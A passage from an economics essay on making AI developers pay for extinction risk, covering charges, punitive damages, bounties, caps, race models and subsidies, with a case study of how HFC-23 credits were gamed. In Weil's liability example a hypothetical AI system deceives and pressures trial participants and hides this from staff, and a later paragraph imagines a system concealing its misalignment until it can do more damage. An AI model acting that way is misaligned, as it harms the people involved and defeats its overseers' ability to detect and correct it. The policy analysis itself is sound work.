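| 0.75%, the world's present death rate | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.19%, extinction from other causes | 1.8% | 23 years |

The wait in the middle row should be a little shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Discounting and a better quality of life after launch would also change the figures. Even so, for people now alive, a more realistic death rate lengthens the delay from months to about a decade. The bottom row is close to the conclusion of *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021). Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish people should accept more risk.

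Delays are less attractive in models where growth is the only benefit. Houlden considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI raises growth to 30 percent. The pause improved welfare only when risk aversion was close to 1, and then only if the planner discounted the future little or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9 percent. With higher risk aversion, the planner would run the AI so briefly that a slightly safer version would not be worth waiting for.

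The cost of delaying an ordinary model release depends on whether later models are delayed too. Suppose six months of extra testing would halve the one-in-a-million risk in the earlier example, avoiding $41.5 billion of expected harm, and that the model would produce its $200 billion of value evenly over two years. If all later models also slip by six months, people get the same benefits half a year later, and at a 3 percent discount rate the delay costs about $3 billion. If the next model arrives on schedule, the first loses a quarter of its useful life, and the delay costs $50 billion, which is more than the testing saves.

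## Punitive damages and fines: collecting a charge that a company cannot pay

The charge for one basis point of extinction risk is $8.3 trillion, which is more than any company is worth. Requiring a developer to pay it before releasing a model would amount to a ban. But if the bill came after the release, the owners could lose no more than the company itself because of limited liability, so raising the bill above the company's value wouldn't deter them any further.

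Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and a release would earn it another $15 billion. The release adds 10 in a million to the risk of extinction, so the charge is $830 billion, but the regulator has only a one-in-ten chance of proving this and collecting. A company with unlimited money would expect to pay $83 billion and would cancel the release. This company's owners have a nine-in-ten chance of keeping $115 billion and a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, which is worth $103.5 billion on average, so they go ahead. Halving the risk would gain them nothing, because a bill of $415 billion would also bankrupt the company. Safety work benefits them financially only if it brings the risk below 1.4 in a million, where the company could survive the bill.

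Lawyers call a company that cannot pay what it owes judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined whether AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, that the smaller start-ups probably would not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might if their investors stayed calm. Anthropic's stock-market value has since reached about $1.75 trillion, so it would now survive too. But $20 billion is the charge for an extinction risk of only 0.24 in a million. The entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers, about $1.1 trillion, would cover the charge for a risk of 13 in a million.

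### Punitive damages for near misses

No court could collect damages after an extinction. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a professor at Touro Law, proposes that courts collect the money earlier, after accidents that people survive. Victims normally receive compensatory damages, which cover the harm they suffered. Weil would add punitive damages when an accident was a near miss, meaning that the same system could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

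In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from the staff. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, for a total of $10 million. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. If the jury had instead found a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, punitive damages would be $830 million per participant under the reference valuation.

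Weil gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S, in a forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

**S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)**

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected from the system. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk of disaster falls when precautions cut the victim's kind of injury by 1 percent. EA is the average elasticity over all the injuries.

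Suppose the developer should have expected the system to harm 100 people through deception and 100 through wrong doses, with $100,000 of harm to each victim. Precautions that halve the deception also halve the risk of disaster, so their elasticity is 1. Precautions that halve the dosing errors cut the risk by only 10 percent, so their elasticity is 0.2, and the average is 0.6. With N at $2 billion, each deceived participant receives $16.7 million and each wrongly dosed participant receives $3.3 million, and the 200 awards add up to $2 billion. The developer therefore has five times as much reason to prevent deception as to prevent wrong doses.

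Whether developers expect to pay the full charge depends on whether courts read CT as the expected or the actual compensable harm. If the clinical trial had a one-in-ten chance of causing the $10 million of compensable harm, the expected compensable harm was $1 million. Dividing by $1 million awards each participant $200 million, or $20 billion in total, and a one-in-ten chance of paying $20 billion matches the $2 billion of expected harm. Weil's example divides by the full $10 million, and his post describes estimating CT as finding out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, the developer would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of what it should.

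Under the correct reading, limited liability is a problem again, because the damages have to grow as near misses become rarer. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the damages are $830 billion if the chance of a near miss is one in ten, and $8.3 trillion if it is one in a hundred. Anthropic's whole value would cover the damages only if the chance of a near miss were at least one in 21.

Developers can also make near misses rarer without making disasters rarer. Suppose a filter catches almost every small deception but leaves the system's underlying tendencies unchanged, so the chance of a near miss falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. The damages should rise to $83 trillion, but a company worth $1.75 trillion can lose only that much, so it now expects to pay at most $1.75 billion for a risk that still costs $83 billion. Weil admits that his scheme works badly if near misses are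 unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little about disasters. He sees no strong reason to expect either, but his own example gives one, because he says the harm could have been much greater if the system had concealed its misalignment until it had the chance to do more damage. Such a system would produce no near miss, and it is the kind that people worried about extinction fear most.

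American law is a further obstacle, because courts require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. The multiple is 200 in the clinical trial and 8,300 for the one-in-a-million risk of extinction. State courts could change the malice or recklessness requirement themselves, but Weil would prefer legislation that settles the matter before any accident.

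### Liability or a tax

Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI risk because he thinks the risk that one training run adds is hard to measure in advance, while the harm is more likely to be traceable to a particular system. A jury that meets after a system has failed also knows more than an official who had to set a tax before the release. A tax suits climate change because carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, but it is very hard to trace a flood to one power station.

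Weil told Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that juries wouldn't have to be accurate as long as their errors were not biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. Liability also leaves developers, who know most about their models, to find out how to make them safe. Weil wants a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to wait six months for better tools. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took reasonable care, so a court need not apply the negligence formula that Johnson considered for colliders.

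These are good reasons to make developers pay for the injuries in the clinical trial, but weaker reasons for punitive damages, because N is the same product of probability and harm that a tax requires. The jury may treat the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known, but it still has to estimate the risk as it stood at the time of release. Weil replies that any safety programme, including ordinary regulation, depends on such an estimate. That is true, but it leaves liability with only a modest advantage over a tax, and liability collects nothing when no near miss occurs.

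Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that scales with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy. This makes the developer bear the cost at release and involves an insurer, who is likely to be more cautious. No private company can insure against extinction, however. Trout suggests that the government could act as the insurer of last resort and charge premiums in proportion to the risk. For extinction, he acknowledges, the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax rather than insurance.

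### Extinction bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed leaving law enforcement to bounty hunters, who keep the fines of the offenders they catch. To deter an offender who may escape, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies this rule to people who build dangerous AI:

**fine = value per life × population × probability of extinction ÷ chance of detection**

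At the reference valuation, a one-in-a-million risk calls for a fine of $83 billion if the authorities always catch the offender, $830 billion if they catch one in ten, and $8.3 trillion if they catch one in a hundred. Weil's scheme gives the same amounts because it makes the same correction, dividing by the chance of a near miss instead of the chance of detection. But detection should be much more likely than a near miss. Model releases are public, so only secret training would need a large correction.

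Extinction Bounties argues that these amounts are far too large to impose even on entire companies, and that much smaller fines would deter people anyway. Someone able to build frontier AI could have many other careers and would be unlikely to choose one that brings a $1 million fine whenever a bounty hunter proves what they are doing. They might accept a single fine in exchange for months of secret work, so hunters could file again for every day the work continued.

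Fines could plausibly deter a graduate choosing a first job, but a company could pay its employees' fines. OpenAI's yearly revenue would cover 50,000 fines of $1 million, or about 137 a day. If bounty hunters could fine 1,000 employees every day for a year, the total would be $365 billion, and few companies would carry on. That total equals the charge for adding a 4.4-in-a-million risk of extinction. But a fine that is the same whether a model adds a risk of one in a billion or one in a thousand is a ban. It gives developers no reason to make a model safer, and it stops harmless work along with dangerous work.

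### When a cap does better than a charge

A regulator can also stop dangerous work directly, with a limit. In 1974 Martin Weitzman worked out when a limit on quantity does better than a price. A regulator who is unsure how much the activity is worth to the company can't predict how much of it the company will do at a given price per unit. A cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost to the company uncertain.

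Suppose a developer gains $50 million from the fiftieth unit of computing power it uses for research, and each further unit brings $1 million less than the one before. The regulator knows this pattern, but the gains could all be $20 million higher or lower than it expects. It can charge $50 million a unit or cap use at 50 units. Under the charge, the developer uses 70 units if the gains are higher than expected and 30 if they are lower. The table compares the two policies when the harm from the fiftieth unit is $50 million.

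| Harm from each further unit | Best amount | Loss under the charge | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $50 million | 30 or 70 units | None | $200 million |
| Rises by $4 million a unit | 46 or 54 units | $640 million | $40 million |

Weitzman's general result, for straight lines like these, is:

**advantage of a charge = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)**

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error, c is how fast the developer's gain falls with each unit, and b is how fast the harm rises. The charge is better if the gain falls faster than the harm rises.

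At the reference valuation, every extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction adds the same $83 billion of harm, so a charge would work better than a cap if a regulator could measure probability directly. In practice it would have to charge for something like computing power, and the danger per unit of computing power probably rises steeply as models become more capable. No payment would compensate people exposed to a risk above about 18 percent. A town that charges too little for soot can also raise the rate next year, but a regulator that charges too little for extinction risk may not get a second attempt. A charge that rose with the harm from each additional unit would work better than either a flat charge or a cap, but the regulator would have to know the whole harm curve.

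A cap also doesn't depend on how much money the company has, because a regulator can refuse permission to a bankrupt lab as easily as to a rich one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a cap on the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three companies go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. The cap allows each company a risk of about 1.6 percent a month. If losing control meant extinction, the cap would permit each company about $1.4 quadrillion of expected harm a month. No developer could pay a charge equal to that harm, and the cap allows it without any charge.

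The cap is so loose because Gan set it at a level that would take about a year of delay to meet, roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up. A regulator would like to promise both that the danger stays under the cap and that no stage of development comes more than 12 months late. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Before any safety research, the final model is 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so its danger has to halve nearly six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, this takes at least 17 months at Gan's assumed rate of progress, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

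One policy that can keep them is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop the models at the original speed. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years.

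Gan compares the choice between his rules to Weitzman's. A cap limits the danger in any one month and lets the delay vary. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the delay is 52 months. A rule that fixes how much computing power goes to research keeps the dates fixed and lets the risk vary. In the worst case, where safety research achieves nothing, slowing down this way raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. The cap can also raise the chance of catastrophe, because it delays development mainly in the late stages, when the models are most dangerous. Gan tried ten versions of his assumptions about safety research, and the cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall in the chance of catastrophe to a 24-point rise. Enforcing the cap also requires an estimate of the monthly danger.

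### A charge in one country

A charge or cap in one country can push development into others, which economists call leakage. Faivre and Cen discuss it among the pitfalls of taxing AI. How much activity moves depends on how rivals respond when one developer slows down.

The most pessimistic answer comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players race to deploy an AI worth V to whoever is first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and an unsafe one costs each player D:

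**payoff from going first = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I**

**payoff from coming second = −(1 − π) × D**

A disaster costs each player the same whichever one deploys first, so it doesn't affect the choice, and each wants to go first once the probability that the AI is safe times the prize (π × V) exceeds the cost of deployment (I). Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is 90 percent likely to be safe, and an unsafe one would cost each player $1 trillion. Both are ready to deploy once the prize passes $111 billion. The winner's expected payoff is negative until the prize reaches $222 billion, and the players' combined payoff is negative until it reaches $333 billion. Tan calls the range from $111 billion to $222 billion the suicide region. A worse disaster widens this region without slowing the race.

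Tan proposes a liability of 2D on whoever deploys, or $2 trillion in this example, which raises the threshold to $333 billion. He concedes that no one could post that much as collateral if D is global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. The sum is so large because, in his equation, the deployer pays it only if the AI proves unsafe. Elsewhere he describes a deposit that the developer forfeits for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens next. If the developer is certain to lose the deposit, $200 billion has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of losing $2 trillion. An ordinary Pigouvian charge has the same advantage over a debt that falls due after the catastrophe. For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the charge would be $83 billion and the debt $83 quadrillion. Even 2D understates the harm, because it counts only the two racers' losses.

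If only one player faces the liability, it waits until the prize reaches $333 billion while the other still deploys at $111 billion. The charge then changes who deploys but not when, and it makes the world less safe if the rival is less careful. This conclusion depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If the second player received half, Tan's race would stop. The conclusion also assumes that the rival would deploy now and at the same risk. If both waited, safety research would have time to make the AI safer.

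Rivals react more helpfully in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More firms make the race faster and more dangerous, and beyond a critical number they keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. But if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, the others should slow down too, according to an article from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026). A charge that a company cannot escape is one way to make that commitment.

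In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AI sooner, but it makes AI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A flat tax on a few large developers could therefore raise the risk by leaving them less to spend on safety. A charge that falls when a developer makes its model safer should avoid most of this problem.

In Gan's race model, when one lab holds back a little, its rivals slow down only if the prize for leading is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whoever wins. The prize must be more than three times as large with three labs, and more than 15 times as large with five. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up. His baseline has three labs and a prize exactly three times as large, so rivals don't respond if one lab holds back a little, and they slow only part of the way if it holds back a lot.

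A country whose labs are ahead has some time before leakage matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan cites an estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between two firms in which the leader can sensibly develop AI somewhat beyond what is safe and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. A national charge that stopped domestic labs might therefore cause little leakage for about a year, after which the most dangerous development would move to labs that do not pay the charge.

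A charge on every lab would do much more. In Gan's race model, three labs each devote half their computing power to research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a charge made each lab count all the danger its own research adds, the share of computing power spent on research would fall to 3.1 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. A common limit on research would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. The charge does less because, at this size, it leaves the labs competing for leadership. A charge that also covered everyone else's losses would slow the labs further.

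Charging every lab would take an international agreement, and Weil doubts that countries, particularly the United States and China, would agree to enforce one another's damages awards. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds to Tan's model a regulator that arranges cooperation between the racers, taxes the extra speed this produces and spends the money on safety research. In this extended model, the suicide region disappears within a finite time if the research does not also make AI more capable. If it does, giving the regulator more capacity does not solve the problem.

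## Paying developers for measured reductions in risk

A government can't tax a foreign lab that does no business there, and it can't collect much from a company whose bill is many times its value. It could instead pay either one for each unit of risk it removes, which gives the same incentive as charging for each unit it adds. At the reference valuation, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would earn a developer $83 billion. If the United States counted only its own 340 million people, at $10 million each, it would pay $3.4 billion for the same reduction.

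### The charge in reverse

Suppose the town pays the soot factory $30 for each tonne it cleans up, instead of charging $30 for each tonne it still emits. The factory still cleans up 30 tonnes, because the thirty-first would cost $31 and earn $30. Under the charge, it spends $465 on cleaning and pays $2,100 for the remaining soot, so it loses $2,565. Under the payment, it spends the same $465 and receives $900, so it gains $435. The factory is therefore $3,000 better off under the payment, or $30 for each of the 100 tonnes it originally emitted.

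The rule for AI is:

**payment = rate × (baseline risk − actual risk)**

The baseline is the risk the developer would have added without the payment. The payment equals a fixed grant of rate × baseline, minus the ordinary charge on the actual risk. As long as the developer can't influence the baseline, the grant doesn't affect its decisions about safety. The table shows a planned model that would add 3 in a million to the risk of extinction, or 2 in a million with $20 billion of safety work.

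| Developer's choice | Result under the charge | Result under the payment |
|---|---|---|
| No safety work | −$249 billion | $0 |
| Safety work | −$186 billion | +$63 billion |
| Gain from doing the work | $63 billion | $63 billion |

The payment also works on companies that a charge can't motivate. In the earlier example of a company worth $100 billion, halving a risk of 10 in a million gained the owners nothing. A payment of $415 billion for the same improvement would give them a strong reason to make it.

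### Who pays

Paying developers to reduce risk, instead of charging them for the danger they create, shifts the cost to the people in danger. That is hard to justify unless nobody can make the developers pay. At the reference valuation, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would cost $83 billion, or $10 for each living person. If the United States paid the whole amount, it would cost each American about $244. A cut of one basis point would cost $8.3 trillion, more than the federal government spends in a year.

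At the domestic rate of $3.4 billion per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, Americans would pay $10 each, but developers would skip any safety work that cost more than that rate. A $20 billion project that cut the risk by one in a million would be worth four times its cost to the world, but no country would fund it alone, except perhaps a very generous one.

### Why subsidies can attract more polluters

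Paying a dangerous business to reduce risk also makes it more profitable, and economists have known since the work of William Baumol and Wallace Oates that this can undo the benefit. Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* explains the simplest case. Before the subsidy, competition has driven profits to zero. The subsidy leads each firm to produce and pollute less, but it also creates profits, which attract new firms until the price falls enough to remove those profits. Customers buy more at the lower price, and total pollution ends up higher than before.

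Suppose three AI labs each add 3 in a million to the risk of extinction, for a total of 9 in a million. The government pays each lab $83 billion to cut its risk to 2 in a million, and the total falls to 6. But the money also attracts two more labs, which take the same payment and add 2 in a million each. The total is now 10, higher than before the payments, and the government has spent $415 billion. A charge of the same size would have discouraged the two new labs and perhaps closed some of the original three.

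The entry of new firms does not always raise total emissions. Kohn cites simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman in which total emissions fall because new firms drive up the cost of a scarce input. Chips and experienced researchers are scarce in AI, so a payment might attract few new labs. It would still help labs that are losing money stay in business.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing a safety-conscious developer makes the whole race safer if its competitors care little enough about safety. If the developers have similar attitudes to safety, it is less clear which one a government should subsidize, or whether it should subsidize any.

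In its guidelines for economic analyses, the EPA (2024) suggests repaying part of a firm's verified costs instead of paying for each unit of reduction. Repaying costs attracts fewer new firms and needs no baseline. But a developer repaid for 80 percent of its safety spending still pays the other 20 percent, so it needs another reason to spend the money, such as a charge.

### The factories that made more gas

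The best-documented case of such a payment going wrong involves HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let rich countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in poorer countries through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying a small amount earned many credits.

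Michael Wara, a law researcher at Stanford, works through the plants' accounts in *The CDM* (2008). A plant produced about 30 grams of HFC-23 for every kilogram of refrigerant, which sold for €1.60. Destroying that HFC-23 cost about €0.09 and earned €3.51 in credits. The nineteen plants that joined accounted for almost all of the developing world's production. Big manufacturers in rich countries were already destroying the gas voluntarily.

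Destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would have cost about $31 million a year. Wara expected rich countries to pay €250 million to €750 million for it, at least ten times as much. Even the top of that range may be too low, because the plants' expected credits totaled 82 million a year, which would cost €820 million at the price of €10 per credit he uses elsewhere.

The plants could also increase what they earned, because the CDM's board based each plant's baseline on its records up to 2004, even though the scheme had been public since 2003. The board assumed that HFC-23 would be at most 3 percent of refrigerant output. The plants reported an average of 2.99 percent, while a DuPont plant in the United States had got as low as 1.3 percent. Output at the participating plants grew by 50 percent over the baseline years, compared with a forecast of 33 percent for the industry. Wara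 concedes that it is impossible to tell from public data whether the plants were responding to demand for refrigerant or to the credits.

Stronger evidence came in 2011, when *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a study by Lambert Schneider, found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Firms in China and India denied manipulating their production data, according to Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters*.

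Russian plants, which earned credits under a different scheme, seem to have gone further. One plant's waste of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2 to 16.9 percent of its useful output once the waste could earn credits. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* gives Schneider's estimate that Russian plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits. At the 2008 price of €20, those would have been worth at least €560 million.

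The CDM may nevertheless have done little damage to the climate overall. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) examined 12 of the projects. In its middle scenario, credits for reductions that never happened came to 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23, and reductions that earned no credit came to 5,941 tonnes. The plants had inflated their baselines, which earned them undeserved credits, but the baselines then stayed fixed while output would have kept growing, so some real reductions went uncredited. The result depends heavily on what the plants would have done without the scheme. If they would soon have installed the equipment anyway, the credits increased emissions by about 8,000 tonnes, but this looks unlikely because no plant in a developing country is known to have installed it without credits. If they never would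 have installed it, emissions fell by 34,000 tonnes.

Buyers still paid far more than the reductions cost. CDC Climat's *Moving from the CDM to "various approaches"* (2014) estimated that paying for the destruction directly through a fund could cost less than $0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, whereas the plants Wara studied were getting €10.

The payments also left no lasting obligation to destroy the gas. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. In *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue*, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, accuses China of threatening to release all its HFC-23 unless the payments continued, and calls this a "climate ransom". According to a later EIA report, global emissions reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019, when most of the original crediting periods had expired. An international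 agreement has required countries to capture and destroy the gas since 2020.

### What the same scheme would do with AI

OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year, and it would receive $83 billion for cutting extinction risk by one in a million, so it too could make more from the payment than from its product. The easiest way to collect would be to exaggerate the baseline. A lab that planned a model with an added risk of 3 in a million could claim that it had planned one with 10 in a million, and receive $581 billion without changing its plans. It could also make the claim true by dropping its usual tests and safeguards until the regulator had set the baseline, then restoring them to collect the payment.

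The regulator would have weaker evidence than the CDM's board did. Waste gas can be metered, but an AI model's baseline risk and actual risk are both estimates, and much of the evidence would come from the developer. The board also limited the gaming by excluding new plants, but that rule would be useless for AI because the dangerous models are the new ones.

DuPont wanted the board to base credits on the best practice anywhere in the world. A regulator could likewise pay only for risk below that of the safest comparable model. No lab could then profit from its carelessness, but the most careless lab would have little reason to improve. If the safest model added a 1 in a million risk of extinction, a lab that cut its model's risk from 6 to 2 in a million would get nothing.

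Paying for voluntary safety can also discourage governments from requiring it. China could have ordered its plants to destroy the gas, but that would have ended their eligibility for credits. Instead, it taxed the credit revenue at 65 percent, which Wara reports raised more than $2 billion. A country whose labs earned tens of billions of dollars for voluntary precautions would be similarly reluctant to require them.

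### What a reduction in extinction risk might cost

An early estimate, AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), puts the cost of lowering the probability of extinction by one basis point at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. The range is so wide because AI Impacts used two unrelated dangers, asteroids and climate change, as stand-ins for AI.

The asteroid figure assumes that $250 million a year would halve a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million. The climate figures assume that cutting emissions, or cooling the planet artificially, would remove most of a 0.01 percent risk. AI Impacts spreads these costs over the 86 years from 2015 to 2100, so the table adds them up, without discounting, to compare them with a single payment. It also includes two later assumptions about spending on safety.

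| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one basis point | Compared with a payment of $8.3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's programme (global catastrophe) | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| Artificial cooling | $98 billion to $980 billion | 1% to 12% |
| Jones's AI safety spending, first dollars | $830 billion | 10% |
| Asteroid defence | $5 trillion | 60% |
| Cutting carbon emissions | $110 trillion to $300 trillion | 13 to 36 times |

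The top row uses Shulman and Thornley's assumption that $400 billion would remove ten basis points of risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's American GDP removes 25 basis points, an average of about $1.2 trillion per basis point. The figure in the table is lower, at $830 billion, because the first dollars reduce risk more than the last.

None of these estimates measures what AI safety costs. AI Impacts points out that its calculation attributes the whole cost of each programme to preventing extinction, though both programmes would also prevent smaller disasters. It also uses the cost of complete solutions, whereas the first spending on a neglected problem probably reduces risk much more cheaply. Some precautions, such as an agreement not to race, might cost society almost nothing.

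If Jones is right, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk costs about $8.3 billion, so a developer would do the work for $83 billion but not for $3.4 billion.

### Bids and prizes

A developer paid $83 billion for work that cost it $8.3 billion would keep about $75 billion, or 90 percent of the payment. Most of this profit is a transfer rather than a loss to the economy, but the government has to raise the money. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, raising $75 billion adds about $19 billion in costs. The developer might also spend its profit on building more powerful models sooner.

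The EPA describes reverse auctions, in which a government buys from the lowest bidders. Suppose three labs could each cut the risk by one in a million, at costs of $2 billion, $5 billion and $9 billion. At the full rate, the government would pay $249 billion for reductions that cost $16 billion. If it bought two reductions at auction and paid both winners the lowest losing bid of $9 billion, it would pay $18 billion.

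But the third reduction would also have been worth buying, at $9 billion for an $83 billion benefit. If the government wants all three, every lab is sure to win, so each can ask for nearly $83 billion. Auctions therefore work best when there are more sellers than reductions to buy, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An auction also doesn't help with baselines.

Prizes suit things that many people could make, because competition is easier to arrange for them. A sponsor names a result and an amount in advance and pays whoever achieves the result, without needing to know what would have happened otherwise. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, thinks the most promising target is verifying how computing power is used, because a sponsor can specify the result in detail. One example is a device that restricts a data centre to running finished models, so that nobody can train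 new ones there. A government could promise to buy a set number of such devices once they meet its standards.

Delaney is pessimistic about specifying what would count as solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. He suggests that a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars could be awarded if a diverse panel of researchers agreed that someone had solved it. The panel would face the same difficulty as a regulator estimating the risk, but only once.

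### Research that rivals can copy

Labs would still do too little safety research under a correctly calculated charge. Suppose four labs each pay the full charge, and one of them could spend $12 billion to find a technique that lowers the risk of any model by 0.1 in a million. The lab would save only $8.3 billion on its own charge, so it would not do the research. If the other three labs copied the technique, they would also save $8.3 billion each, bringing the total benefit to $33.2 billion. A $4 billion grant would make the project worthwhile for the lab.

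The EPA gives this kind of spillover as a reason for governments to fund research on pollution control alongside other policies. The grant pays for inventing the technique, and the charge gives the other three labs a reason to use it. A patent could also reward the inventor, but licence fees might discourage some labs from using a technique that the public wants all of them to use. Grants can backfire if the research also makes models more capable, as in Kapelko's model.

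The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument for American public funding of research on how AI agents behave and interact. It expects the market to underinvest in experimental work with no immediate commercial use.

### Taxing chips to pay for it

Jones ends his August 2025 slides by asking how to make AI labs take account of the extinction risk they impose on others, and whether to "tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research". GPUs are the chips that train and run most AI models. He raised the idea again in his January 2026 interview with Gilson but did not propose a tax rate.

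Suppose buyers spend $400 billion a year on AI chips at $40,000 each. If sales didn't fall, a tax of $10,000 a chip would raise the $100 billion that Jones considers easy to justify. At the reference valuation, $100 billion is the charge for an added extinction risk of 1.2 in a million a year. If the sceptics' 0.12 percent were spread evenly between 2024 and 2100, the yearly risk would be about 16 in a million and the charge $1.3 trillion, 13 times as much. A tax that funds a reasonable safety budget can therefore be far smaller than the Pigouvian charge.

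A chip tax is also the same whether the chip answers customers' questions or trains a dangerous model, so it gives a developer no reason to make any particular model safer. Faivre and Cen's list of arguments against AI taxes includes the danger that firms will treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before. In its favour, they note that it could pay for oversight and use the existing tax administration.

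The EPA describes a combined tax and payment that would deal with part of this problem. Buyers pay a deposit on a product that is easy to count, and get the deposit back when they show that they used or disposed of the product safely. For a refrigerant, the refund would go to anyone who recycled the gas. A lab could pay a $10,000 deposit on each chip and recover it by proving that the chip had only run finished models, or that an approved auditor had checked what the chip trained. The lab knows most about how it uses its chips, and the refund would give it a reason to supply the evidence. The EPA cautions that such schemes work best when use of the product is closely related to the harm, and that they can be expensive to run.

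Public money for AI safety has so far gone to research costs, not to measured reductions in risk. In 2025 the British government launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon's cloud division and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund offered grants of up to £1 million and computing power. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier.

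The fund has since grown. Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports that more than 800 teams applied for the first round and 60 won grants. Griffin expected a second round in the summer, but AISI's project page, *The Alignment Project*, describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. At the reference valuation, the £27 million (about $36 million) would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 2.3 billion.
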